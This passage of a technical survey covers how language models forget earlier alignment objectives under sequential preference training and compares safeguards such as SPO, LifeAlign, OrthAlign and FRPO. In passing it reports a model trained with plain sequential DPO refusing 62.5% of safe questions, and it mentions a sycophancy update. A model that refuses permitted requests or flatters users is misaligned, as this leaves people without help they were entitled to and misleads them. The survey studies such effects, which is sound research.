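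Suppose four responses are equally likely and a new reward gives them weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 1/2. If the old rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, their average is also 1/2, but no response scores on both, so the average product is 0 and the covariance is $0 - 1/4 = -1/4$. If the old rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 1, one response scores on both, so the average product is 1/4 and the covariance is 0. If the old rewards are the same as the new weights, the average product is 1/2 and the covariance is +1/4. With a step size of 0.1, the average old reward falls from 0.5 to about 0.475 in the first case, stays at 0.5 in the second, and rises to about 0.525 in the third.

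Lu and Jiang derived the law for joint training, where $s$ is the scalarised reward. The derivation does not require $s$ to include the old reward, so the law also covers sequential refinement, where $s$ is the new reward alone. An old objective can therefore fall even if the new reward does not directly penalise it. This happens when, among the responses the model currently gives, those the new reward favours tend to be worse by the old standard.

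The covariance between the old and new rewards can change sign during training. Suppose a model can reply with a curt brush-off, a full answer or a ramble. An old reward for usefulness scores these 0, 1 and 0, and a new reward for detail scores them 0, 1 and 2. If the model gives brush-offs 80% of the time and the other two replies 10% each, the covariance is +0.07, so rewarding detail makes the model more useful. Once it rambles 80% of the time and gives the other two replies 10% each, the covariance is −0.07 and the same reward makes it less useful, so stopping earlier would have kept the gain.

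In joint training on a test of instruction following, Lu and Jiang found that helpfulness, which had the smallest covariance with the combined score, did not improve, while obedience to the stated constraints, which had a far larger covariance, did. The law does not explain why models differ. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained for accuracy, brevity and clarity on mathematics problems, it became less accurate under almost all of the nine established weighting methods they tried. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum reduced accuracy. Lu and Jiang relate the difference to the geometry of each model, including how much probability it assigns to the best answer at the start.

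### Gradients that hardly conflict

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that direct opposition between the old and new objectives is probably not the main cause of the declines on HH-RLHF. During the second round, they compared the gradient of the new objective's loss with the gradient of the old one. The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space that increases it fastest, and training moves the weights the other way. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, −1 means they are opposed, and 0 means they are at right angles. All eight average cosines lay between −0.007 and +0.028. Similarly, the second round moved the adapter weights by 4.5% to 16.1% of their length, almost exactly at right angles to their existing direction. The researchers suggest drift, unequal signal strength or the absence of old data as possible causes instead.

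In the four-response example, the cosine and the covariance agree. If the model has one adjustable number per response, the gradients of the two average rewards have cosines of −1, 0 and +1 in the three cases. A real network differs because every prompt depends on the same weights and because each gradient comes from a small batch of examples. Batch noise alone could hide a strong conflict. Suppose each measured gradient is the true one plus independent random noise ten times as long. Two exactly opposed objectives would then show a cosine of $-1/101$, or about −0.01, close to the values measured in HH-RLHF. Nobody has measured the noise in this experiment, so the small cosines are compatible with either a hidden conflict or none.

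Near-zero cosines are compatible with forgetting for another reason. Near the end of training on the old objective, its loss is close to a minimum and its average gradient is close to zero, so the cosine compares the new gradient mostly with noise. Moving away from a minimum raises the loss in almost any direction, by an amount that depends on the curvature and grows with the square of the distance moved. An update orthogonal to the old gradient can therefore still raise the old loss, so safeguards that make new updates orthogonal to old ones may not prevent forgetting.

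The covariance and the cosine therefore measure different things. A developer can estimate the covariance by sampling responses from the current model and scoring them with the old and new reward models. The result shows which way the old reward will move at first on the prompts used for the new training. It does not cover other prompts, because the derivation treats the responses to each prompt as free to change separately. It also does not predict the outcome of a long run, and in DPO with $\beta = 0.3$ the factor that replaces $\eta$ is about 3.3, which is not a small step. The cosine does include the effect of shared weights, since the old gradient comes from old examples. But it leaves out the size of the gradients, and this study measured it only for the adapter parameters, at five to eight points in each run.

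### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

The source of the training responses may matter as much as the objective. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers, usually written by people or another model, while reinforcement learning (RL) trains it on its own answers. Two 2025 studies found that RL damages older abilities much less than SFT does.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of models with different settings using both RL and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), to compare the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method offered. For RL they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and rewards each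 relative to the others, without a KL penalty. As the RL models improved on the new task, their benchmark scores stayed nearly level, while the scores of SFT models with the same new-task performance fell substantially.

Of the quantities the researchers tested, the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment ($R^2 = 0.96$) and 71% in the language models. In the same image experiment, measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for between 34% and 58%.

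The image experiment also shows why RL might stay closer to the original model. A small network was trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network outputs "4" with probability 0.6, "6" with 0.2, and odd digits with 0.2. RL removes the odd answers and keeps the others in proportion, at 0.75 and 0.25. Supervised training on a dataset that labels every even image "0" also leads to perfect accuracy, but it replaces all the network's existing answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that with right-or-wrong rewards the basic form of RL converges to the correct policy nearest to the starting one. SFT can do even better with well-chosen labels. The network forgot less than it did under RL when it was trained on the labelling with the smallest possible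 divergence from the original model.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same main result in *Retaining by Doing*, using four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then tested their other abilities, including safety. On the arithmetic puzzle, SFT raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4. GRPO raised accuracy by 60.4 points without lowering the average on other tasks. The result was less clear for instruction following, where SFT produced a larger gain than GRPO (25.2 points against 18.4) but a much larger drop on other tasks (27.8 against 3.4).

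RL differs from SFT in several ways, so both groups tested which difference explains why RL causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL preserved old abilities even when the model learned only from correct answers, while training on fixed pairs of good and bad answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty and saw little change, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. Both groups attributed the difference to on-policy data, meaning responses from the model as it stands during training. Using answers the model had written before training began was not enough to prevent forgetting. But when Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass, ordinary SFT on the correct ones caused little or no forgetting and was more efficient than full RL.

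They disagree with *RL's Razor* about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Across their runs, the correlation between the two was only 0.52, and the form of SFT with the higher divergence sometimes caused less forgetting. For example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost 14.0 points on general knowledge with one form of SFT at a divergence of 3.0, but 11.9 points with the other at 9.2. Pooling tasks with very different scales of divergence may partly explain the weak correlation, since SFT on the arithmetic puzzle produced divergences in the hundreds. But pooling does not explain the reversal within a single task, so a high divergence seems to be a useful warning sign of forgetting but not a reliable measure of it.

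These findings don't clearly predict how much DPO forgets in preference training. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, which places it with the methods that forgot more, but it also has a reference model, which the fixed-pair method in *RL's Razor* lacked. Neither study compared DPO with RL on the same preference objectives. Some of the losses in HH-RLHF might have been smaller with fresh responses, but this is a guess.

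### Old prompts and the wrong KL penalty

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (July 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues challenged the idea that RL largely solves the problem of forgetting. They argue that earlier tests used tasks that were too old or too similar to each other, and that a model can easily keep a skill if its pre-training included data similar to the test data. They built a sequence of five newer image-and-text tasks, covering medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts, and trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on them in order.

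The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks, measured first right after training on each task and then for all five at the end. GSPO is a newer method related to GRPO, and CPO is the remedy the researchers propose.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.5% → 35.3% | 62.8% → 40.3% | 62.6% → 42.6% |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.9% → 44.3% | 59.3% → 48.5% | 66.1% → 56.6% |
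| GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8% → 42.3% | 58.7% → 52.2% | not reported |
| GSPO | 64.7% → 49.9% | 70.1% → 55.9% | 69.4% → 55.6% |
| CPO | 65.3% → 53.8% | 69.7% → 67.3% | 69.2% → 67.5% |

Without the remedy, RL clearly caused forgetting. GRPO and GSPO lost between 9 and 15 points, and the 4-billion-parameter model also fell from 59.5% to 53.1% under GRPO on a set of outside benchmarks. SFT lost 20 points or more at every model size, so the results contradict the claim that RL is immune to forgetting but support the weaker claim that it forgets less than SFT. Chen and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in a simulation, where RL began to forget once the new target was far from anything the model already did.

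Luo and colleagues attribute forgetting to where the usual KL penalty applies. When GRPO includes this penalty, it compares the trained model with its reference on prompts from the current task, which leaves the model unconstrained on prompts from earlier tasks, where forgetting happens. The researchers say that the current-task penalty fails to reduce forgetting, but their figures show forgetting falling from about 11 points to 6.5 in both models for which they report the comparison. The penalty also made the models learn less, and final accuracy rose in one and fell in the other.

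A penalty on old prompts would come with a guarantee. Let $\bar D$ be the average KL divergence per token between the old model and the new one, measured on old prompts along responses that the old model writes. If responses have at most $H$ tokens and the old reward varies by at most $B$, then

$$\big|\,\text{old score before} - \text{old score after}\,\big| \;\le\; B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

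For responses of 200 tokens and a reward between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.0001 per token limits the change in average reward to 0.1. A divergence of 0.01 per token gives a limit of 1, which is no restriction because the reward can't change by more than that anyway. The formula therefore shows that divergence is the right quantity to control, but it can't be used to predict how much a given model will forget.

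Measuring $\bar D$ requires old prompts, which a developer may not have. Continual policy optimisation (CPO) replaces it with a penalty on changes to the weights. The divergence and its slope are both zero at the old weights $\tilde\theta$, so for small changes the divergence is roughly quadratic, $\tfrac12(\theta-\tilde\theta)^\top F(\theta-\tilde\theta)$, where the Fisher matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the old responses are to each weight. This curvature lets sideways updates do harm. Estimating $F$ takes a lot of computation and also needs old data, so CPO approximates it with less computation by assuming that a task depends on the weights that moved most while the model learned it.

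After each task, CPO marks the fastest-moving fraction of weights in every parameter tensor and adds them to a growing protected set. While the model learns the next task, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{|P|}\sum_{k \in P} \big|\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k\big|$$

where $P$ is the protected set and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For training, the developer has to keep the previous checkpoint and a list of protected weights, but no old prompts, answers or reward models.

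In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, CPO cut the loss to about 2 points while learning new tasks almost as well as GSPO. The averages somewhat overstate its advantage, because more than half of its lead over GSPO in the 4-billion model comes from one task, navigation, where it finished at 73.7% against 43.2%. In the smallest model it still lost 11.5 points, about as many as plain GRPO. Choosing the protected weights at random gave a final accuracy of 56.2% in the 4-billion model, barely above GSPO's 55.9%, so choosing them by movement matters. But squaring the changes in the penalty, as the quadratic formula would suggest, gave only 57.4%, compared with 67.3% for absolute values. Luo and colleagues explain that a squared penalty allows many tiny changes that add up. The derivation helps to explain which weights to protect, but most of the benefit depends on the absolute-value penalty,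 which does not come from the derivation. All five tasks have answers that a program can mark right or wrong, so whether protecting the fastest-moving weights would preserve something like harmlessness is untested.

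## Continuing training with safeguards for earlier objectives

A developer who has kept more from earlier rounds than CPO needs can protect an old objective more directly. They can include the old reward in the new loss, put old preference pairs back into the training data, or keep the new update out of the directions the old update used. A developer can also prepare a model in advance by changing how it learns the old objective.

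### Adding the old reward to the new loss

Sequential preference optimisation (SPO) is DPO with a floor under the earlier rewards. Lou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), write round $n$ as

$$\max_{\pi_n}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_n(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_{n-1}] \le H_0, \quad \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(x,y)\big] \ge H_i \;\text{ for every } i<n$$

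The responses $y$ come from the new model $\pi_n$. $H_0$ limits its distance from the previous model, and $H_i$ is the lowest acceptable average for old reward $i$. For the second round, the solution is

$$\pi_2^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_2(x)}\, \pi_1(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha\, r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much extra the old reward counts. In the ideal case $\pi_1$ already contains $r_1$ once, so this policy is proportional to $\pi_0 \exp[((1+\alpha)\,r_1 + r_2)/\beta]$, and plain sequential DPO is the case $\alpha = 0$. In their main experiments Lou and colleagues fix $\alpha$ in advance, which guarantees no particular floor. They also propose adjusting it during training to hold the old reward near a chosen level.

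SPO needs no reward models, because the first round's reward is recoverable from the change in the model's probabilities, as in DPO. For a pair labelled for the new objective, let

$$\phi_1 = \log\frac{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \phi_2 = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

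The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\phi_2 - \alpha\beta\phi_1)\big]$$

If $\phi_1$ is positive, the first round also favoured $y_w$, so the two objectives agree about this pair; if it is negative, they conflict. The gradient pushes the model towards $y_w$ with a strength proportional to $\sigma(\alpha\beta\phi_1 - \beta\phi_2)$. At the start of the round $\phi_2$ is zero, so this factor would be 0.5 for every pair under plain DPO. Under SPO it is 0.73 for a pair with $\alpha\beta\phi_1 = 1$ and 0.27 for a pair with $\alpha\beta\phi_1 = -1$. SPO therefore protects the old objective by learning less from the pairs that contradict it, although it still pushes the model towards $y_w$ on those pairs.

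The developer has to store the earlier models' log-probabilities for the training responses. If a round uses new responses, the developer needs the earlier checkpoints to score them. Each later round adds the same $\alpha$ to the weight of every earlier reward, so after three ideal rounds the weights would be $1+2\alpha$, $1+\alpha$ and 1, from the oldest reward to the newest.

Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models for helpfulness and then for harmlessness, on a version of PKU-SafeRLHF to which they had added harmless but useless refusals. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter SPO model gave a better answer than plain sequential DPO on 78.0% of the helpfulness questions in AlpacaEval. It won only 40.5% of the comparisons on harmlessness questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, so preserving helpfulness left it less harmless than plain sequential DPO. Plain sequential DPO refused 62.5%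 of 200 safe questions after one pass over the harmlessness data, while SPO refused none even after five. When the models were trained on the unaltered dataset, with harmlessness first, SPO won about 76% of comparisons on harmlessness and was also slightly ahead on helpfulness.

A test with artificial objectives separates forgetting from conflict between objectives. Each of four training rounds rewarded a different marker token, and a response could contain all four, so the objectives did not conflict. After the last round, 50.3% of SPO's responses contained all four markers. Plain sequential DPO produced the last marker in 99.7% of responses and the three earlier ones in 10.7%, 1.3% and 0%. The ideal formula predicts that all four rewards should survive, so the loss of the earlier markers is forgetting caused by real training on limited data.

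When Lou and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.05, the helpfulness reward after the harmlessness round rose from 1.42 to 6.53. Raising $\alpha$ further to 0.7 added only another 0.60. The size of the first increase is hard to explain, because with $\alpha$ at 0.05 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the extra term in the loss is $0.005\,\phi_1$, so $\phi_1$ would have to reach 100 to shift the argument of the sigmoid by 0.5.

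SPO's main weakness is that it compares old and new preferences only on the new dataset. In these experiments, the objectives were different labels on a shared pool of responses, so the new data also covered the old objective. But a developer adding a criterion for emotional reliance would have mostly conversations about attachment, and nothing in the loss would keep the model's replies to requests for weapons instructions from changing.

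### Replaying old pairs and damping the update

Unlike SPO, replay puts old prompts back into training. Early tests of continual RLHF used few tasks. CPPO (2024), a version of PPO that adjusts how much each sample contributes, was tested on a single dataset of Reddit summaries split in two, and COPR (2025), which regularises the policy, was tested on three datasets. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticises both for testing on so few tasks and uses six: general instructions, question answering, harmlessness, helpfulness, a second safety dataset and truthfulness.

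After each round, LifeAlign copies a random 20% of the new pairs into a buffer of fixed size and discards the oldest pairs when it is full. The next round trains on the buffer and the new data together. Let $m$ be the margin inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss. LifeAlign replaces that loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FPO}} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^2 \log \sigma(m)$$

The squared factor shrinks as the model becomes more confident about a pair. The gradient from a pair with a margin of 0 is about 4 times as large as from one with a margin of 2 under DPO, and about 61 times as large with the squared factor. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model has not learned or has started to lose. Li and colleagues describe the factor as close to 1 for unlearned pairs, but at a margin of 0 it is 0.25. This selection depends on using a reference model from before the earlier rounds. If the reference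 were updated each round, old and new pairs would all start with a margin of 0 and receive equal weight.

LifeAlign then edits the adapter update that training produced. It discards the weakest components, keeping enough to hold 90% of the update's squared size. Next it splits the remainder into a part $u_{\parallel}$ that lies in the space spanned by previous rounds' updates and a part $u_{\perp}$ at right angles to that space, and adds

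$$u_{\perp} + \lambda\, u_{\parallel}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

to the weights. The developer therefore has to store the buffer of old pairs and the update from every past round. Li and colleagues treat $u_{\parallel}$ as the part that conflicts with earlier learning. But an update can lie along an old one and point the same way, in which case halving it also halves a reinforcement.

When LifeAlign was used to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on six tasks in sequence, the model's scores from an AI judge on the first five tasks rose by an average of 1.31 points between the end of each task's training and the end of the sequence. Scores fell by 6.66 points with ordinary replay, 9.21 with plain sequential training and 10.2 with the researchers' version of CPPO. LifeAlign's final average was 57.42, about level with the 57.01 of a model trained on all six tasks together. The result held with the task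 order reversed and on a Llama model, but scores on a Mistral model fell by 1.74 points.

Most of the benefit came from editing the update. The average change was −4.47 with only the new loss and −0.01 with only the editing step. The comparison removed pruning and projection together, so it doesn't show which mattered. A few past updates span a tiny part of a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, so unrelated updates would barely overlap with them. However, results peaked at $\lambda = 0.5$ when the researchers varied it, which suggests there was some overlap to remove.

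The method's weak point is its buffer of old preference data, which can contain private conversations. Li and colleagues leave a version without replay to future work. The buffer also drops its oldest pairs first, so a long series of releases would gradually remove the earliest objectives from the data.

### Keeping the update out of old directions

OrthAlign goes further than LifeAlign and tries to exclude the overlap while the model trains. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, start from the adapter $\Delta W$ that the first round produced, for example for safety, and apply singular value decomposition:

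$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term responds to one input direction $v_i$ and writes to one output direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The terms with large $\sigma_i$ do the work of the old objective. OrthAlign collects $k$ of the remaining output directions in a matrix $\hat U$ and projects the gradient of the new loss onto them:

$$\Delta W_{\mathrm{new}} = \hat U \hat U^{\top}\, \nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{new}}(W)$$

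To choose $k$, the developer artificially strengthens some unused directions, measures how much a reward on old safety examples falls, and takes the largest $k$ that keeps the fall within a tolerance. By default, at least two-thirds of the original reward must remain. The developer must therefore keep the old adapter and some old prompts with their preferred responses, although training doesn't use these examples.

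Lin and colleagues give two guarantees. The useful reading of the first is that if an update avoids the $k$ directions in which an old loss curves most steeply, and the old gradient lies entirely within those directions, then

$$\ell_{\mathrm{old}}(\theta + \Delta\theta) - \ell_{\mathrm{old}}(\theta) \;\le\; \tfrac12\, \lambda_{k+1} \|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

where $\lambda_{k+1}$ is the largest curvature outside them and the loss is approximately quadratic. Lin and colleagues actually write this for a safety score where higher is better, so as printed the inequality limits how much safety can improve. There is also a gap between theory and method. The theorem concerns directions of high curvature, while the algorithm uses the singular vectors of an adapter, and nothing in the proof shows that the two coincide. The second guarantee is that $T$ updates, each with a norm of at most $\tau$, raise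 the norm of a layer by at most $T\tau$. That follows from the triangle inequality for any updates of limited size, orthogonal or not, and it does not show that old behaviour survives.

The motivation for OrthAlign is that objectives interfere because their gradients have a non-zero inner product. Bhandari and colleagues' results count against this explanation, since in their adapters the gradients were already almost orthogonal, as were the successive updates, and the old objective still declined. But OrthAlign imposes a stricter condition than the one they measured. They treated all the adapter's parameters as one long vector and took a single angle, whereas OrthAlign separates the output directions of each layer. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and let

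$$\Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two updates are exactly orthogonal as vectors of four numbers, but for the input $(1,1)$ the old update adds 1 to the first output and the new one subtracts 1, which cancels the old effect. OrthAlign would rule out $\Delta W_2$ because it changes the same output, and would allow only changes to the second row. Bhandari and colleagues' finding therefore undermines the stated reason for OrthAlign but doesn't show that the method fails.

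Separate output directions don't rule out interference either. An old prompt still activates the new update, which adds to the layer's output, and later layers process all of that output. The reply may therefore change even if the old signal reaches the next layer intact.

The table shows results for a Llama 3 model trained for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness, using UltraFeedback for the last two. The first column of scores gives the share of harmless replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. RS-DPO builds preference pairs from sampled responses that a reward model has scored, and KnOTS aligns adapters before merging them.

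| Method | Harmless replies | Helpfulness win rate | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7% | 50.0% | 53.4% |
| Plain DPO | 52.7% | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| SPO | 58.4% | 71.1% | 64.2% |
| RS-DPO | 80.6% | 71.9% | 63.9% |
| Rewarded soup with DPO models | 56.2% | 60.0% | 64.6% |
| KnOTS | 82.3% | 63.7% | 61.8% |
| OrthAlign | 87.3% | 71.6% | 66.6% |

A model trained with DPO on harmlessness alone scored 90.4%, so OrthAlign kept nearly all of its performance on the first objective through two further rounds. In the conference version's abstract, Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.96%. OrthAlign's lead over the next-best method is smaller, at 3.0 to 5.8 points on the three-objective average across two models and two datasets.

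Retention was much worse in the opposite order. DPO on helpfulness alone reached a win rate of 77.2%, but a harmlessness round under OrthAlign then lowered it to 61.9%, leaving less than half of the gain over the starting model. Lin and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to training order because the average of the two objectives hardly changed (77.3% against 79.6%), but a developer who wants to keep helpfulness can't see this loss from the average.

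It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from orthogonality. The first adapter has rank 16, so its remaining singular values are all zero, and the corresponding directions are chosen arbitrarily from the thousands that the adapter leaves unused. As the researchers increased the number of directions available to the new update from 12 to 26, harmlessness fell from 93.8% to 81.3%. An update restricted to so few directions may preserve old behaviour mainly because it changes the model less. Training in an equally small random subspace would test this, much as Luo and colleagues tested CPO with randomly chosen weights.

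Lin and colleagues also argue that merging inevitably weakens each specialist because it is a compromise between them. Their results support this for the rewarded soup, which scored lower on average than plain DPO in three of the four settings. "Inevitably" is too strong, though, since KnOTS beat plain DPO on average in all four. Lou and colleagues found a less one-sided result when they compared SPO with the average of a helpful and a harmless model. SPO won 79.0% of comparisons on helpfulness but only 41.2% on harmlessness.

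### Preparing a model for later training

SPO, LifeAlign and OrthAlign all depend on whoever trains the model next, who may use an ordinary method instead. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, try to make the first round robust to whatever follows. Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO), looks for a policy whose reward stays high even after the most damaging small change:

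$$\max_{\theta}\; \Big\{ \min_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] \Big\} \quad \text{with} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big] \le \rho$$

Here $Q$ stands for any model that later training might produce within a divergence of $\rho$. The limit applies to the average over prompts, so $Q$ may change a lot on some prompts if it changes little on others. The inner minimum has an exact solution, which lets the developer train without searching for the worst $Q$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the average reward in the usual objective gives way to

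$$-\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x \log\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

and as $\lambda$ grows this returns to the ordinary average. A small $\lambda$ gives bad responses much more influence. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 0.9, and another earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Both average 0.9, but with $\lambda = 0.2$ the first still scores 0.9 and the second only 0.45. The difference makes sense because later training can easily make an occasional bad response common, and has much further to go if the model almost never gives one.

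FRPO modifies GRPO and needs no extra computation. It takes the prompts and reward for the old objective, plus a value for $\lambda$. Nothing has to be stored for the next round, which can use any method.

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics problems until it solved about 73% of a 500-problem test, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 programming examples. Mathematics accuracy fell to 42.3% with GRPO but only to 64.5% with FRPO at $\lambda = 2$, and the two models scored about the same on programming (62.5% and 62.4%). With other values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 4, mathematics accuracy fell to between 53.6% and 63.1%. The programming stage used LoRA because tuning all the weights caused a substantial drop in mathematics accuracy.

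In the safety experiments, the researchers trained Mistral and Qwen models with FRPO or GRPO on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned them on general instructions or school mathematics. After fine-tuning, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models and learned the mathematics about as well. FRPO also preserved more of the safety reward across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate and other settings. Mixing responses to 5% of the safety prompts into the mathematics data improved retention further, so a developer can combine FRPO with replay.

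FRPO's advantage was less clear in a second round of RL for helpfulness, the case closest to adding a new reward objective. Lower values of $\lambda$ preserved more safety but gave less helpfulness, and GRPO and most of the FRPO models lay on the same Pareto front. Preparation therefore changed the balance between safety and helpfulness but did not remove the conflict between them.

The theory covers smaller changes than the experiments do. It suggests setting $\lambda$ to about $\mathrm{std}(r)/\sqrt{2\rho}$. Using a reward standard deviation of 0.07 and divergences between 0.02 and 0.3, Sabbaghi and colleagues get a range of 0.09 to 0.35, which includes the 0.2 that worked best for safety. But those divergences are per token, while $\rho$ applies to whole responses. At 0.1 per token, a 200-token response has a divergence of about 20. The case for FRPO therefore rests more on the experiments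 than on the worst-case guarantee. If a model has already learned its old objectives through ordinary RLHF, the developer would have to repeat that stage to use FRPO.

### What the safeguards assume about earlier objectives

SPO treats the change that earlier rounds made to the model's probabilities as the old objective, and OrthAlign does the same with the change they made to the weights. Both can therefore preserve behaviour that nobody wrote down, including faults. They also require a separate checkpoint or adapter for each stage, which a developer who starts from somebody else's finished model may not have. LifeAlign protects mainly what its stored pairs illustrate, and FRPO protects what its reward measured during the first round. FRPO would have had no signal for the ability to rhyme that Llama 2-Chat lost, and a replay buffer would have covered it only by chance.

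These safeguards also assume that the old objective is still correct. If a new rule reverses part of it, SPO gives the least weight to the pairs that teach the change. Training on LifeAlign's buffer keeps reinforcing the old answer until someone removes the outdated examples, and FRPO will have made the old behaviour harder to train away. Developers have to work out which parts of the earlier objectives the new one replaces before using any of these safeguards.

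## Retraining on all objectives at once

Retraining from the shared checkpoint $\theta_0$ lets a developer correct an outdated rule before training starts, by deleting the preference pairs or rewriting the reward that expressed it. The new model then doesn't have to unlearn the rule. But the run has to include every old objective the developer wants to keep.

### The steps of a joint run

The developer first collects the reward model and the prompts for each objective, old and new. The prompts are needed as well as the reward models because a model learns little from a harmlessness reward if all the training prompts are about cooking.

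The scores then need a common scale. Suppose a harmlessness reward ranges from −10 to 10 over a model's responses and a helpfulness reward from 0 to 1. With equal weights, harmlessness would count about twenty times as much. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) rescales every reward linearly to a range of roughly 0 to 1.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalises each reward within the group of responses to the same prompt, then adds the results. Plain GRPO adds the rewards first and normalises the sum, which can hide differences between responses. Suppose two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail checks. If one fails both and the other passes one, GRPO gives them training signals of −0.71 and 0.71. The signals are the same if the other response passes both, so GRPO gives it no extra credit for the second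 pass. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 in that case. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained to use software tools, switching from GRPO to GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%, over five runs.

Once the rewards are on one scale, the developer chooses the weights $w_i$ and trains $\theta_0$ on the scalarised reward, with $\pi_0$ as the reference model. The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model whose developers combined automatically checkable rewards, learned reward models and a length reward with an explicit weight.

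Finally, the developer tests each objective separately, because the combined score can rise while the score on an old objective falls. If an old objective's score has dropped too far, the developer changes the objectives' weights and retrains from $\theta_0$.

### Old rewards count for less

Suppose a developer trained the current model on two rewards, weighted 0.5 each, and now adds a third. The weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The table compares two possible answers to the same prompt.

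| Answer | First reward | Second reward | New reward | Old mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

A scores higher under the old mix and B scores higher under the new one, so the retrained model will tend to do worse on the first reward, even though the run included both old rewards. If the two old rewards keep equal weights, A scores higher than B only while the new reward's weight is below 1/7, or about 0.14.

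Adding a reward weakens the old ones even if it doesn't conflict with them. In the exact solution of the RLHF problem, each reward enters the exponent as $w_i r_i/\beta$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and one response scores 0.3 higher than another on the first reward and the same on the rest. At a weight of 0.5, training multiplies its relative odds by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. If the new reward reduces that weight to 0.4, the factor falls to $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. The developer can restore the old strength by lowering $\beta$ to 0.08, but this weakens the penalty on drift. It would not help answer A, because a lower $\beta$ strengthens the new reward as well. OpenAI suspected a similar effect in the GPT-4o sycophancy update.

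Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 coding problems, with one reward for the share of tests passed and another for answers that were both correct and within 4,000 tokens. They then repeated the training with a third reward, for code that ran without errors. The table compares the two runs with GRPO on four sets of test problems.

| Test set | Tests passed, two → three rewards | Answers over the length limit | Programs with errors |
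|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2% → 68.1% | 5.2% → 11.2% | 25.0% → 20.3% |
| CodeContests | 63.2% → 65.6% | 14.2% → 19.3% | 14.1% → 3.9% |
| Codeforces | 68.1% → 69.5% | 18.1% → 16.9% | 7.0% → 2.5% |
| Taco | 45.1% → 44.4% | 11.8% → 14.7% | 37.7% → 30.0% |

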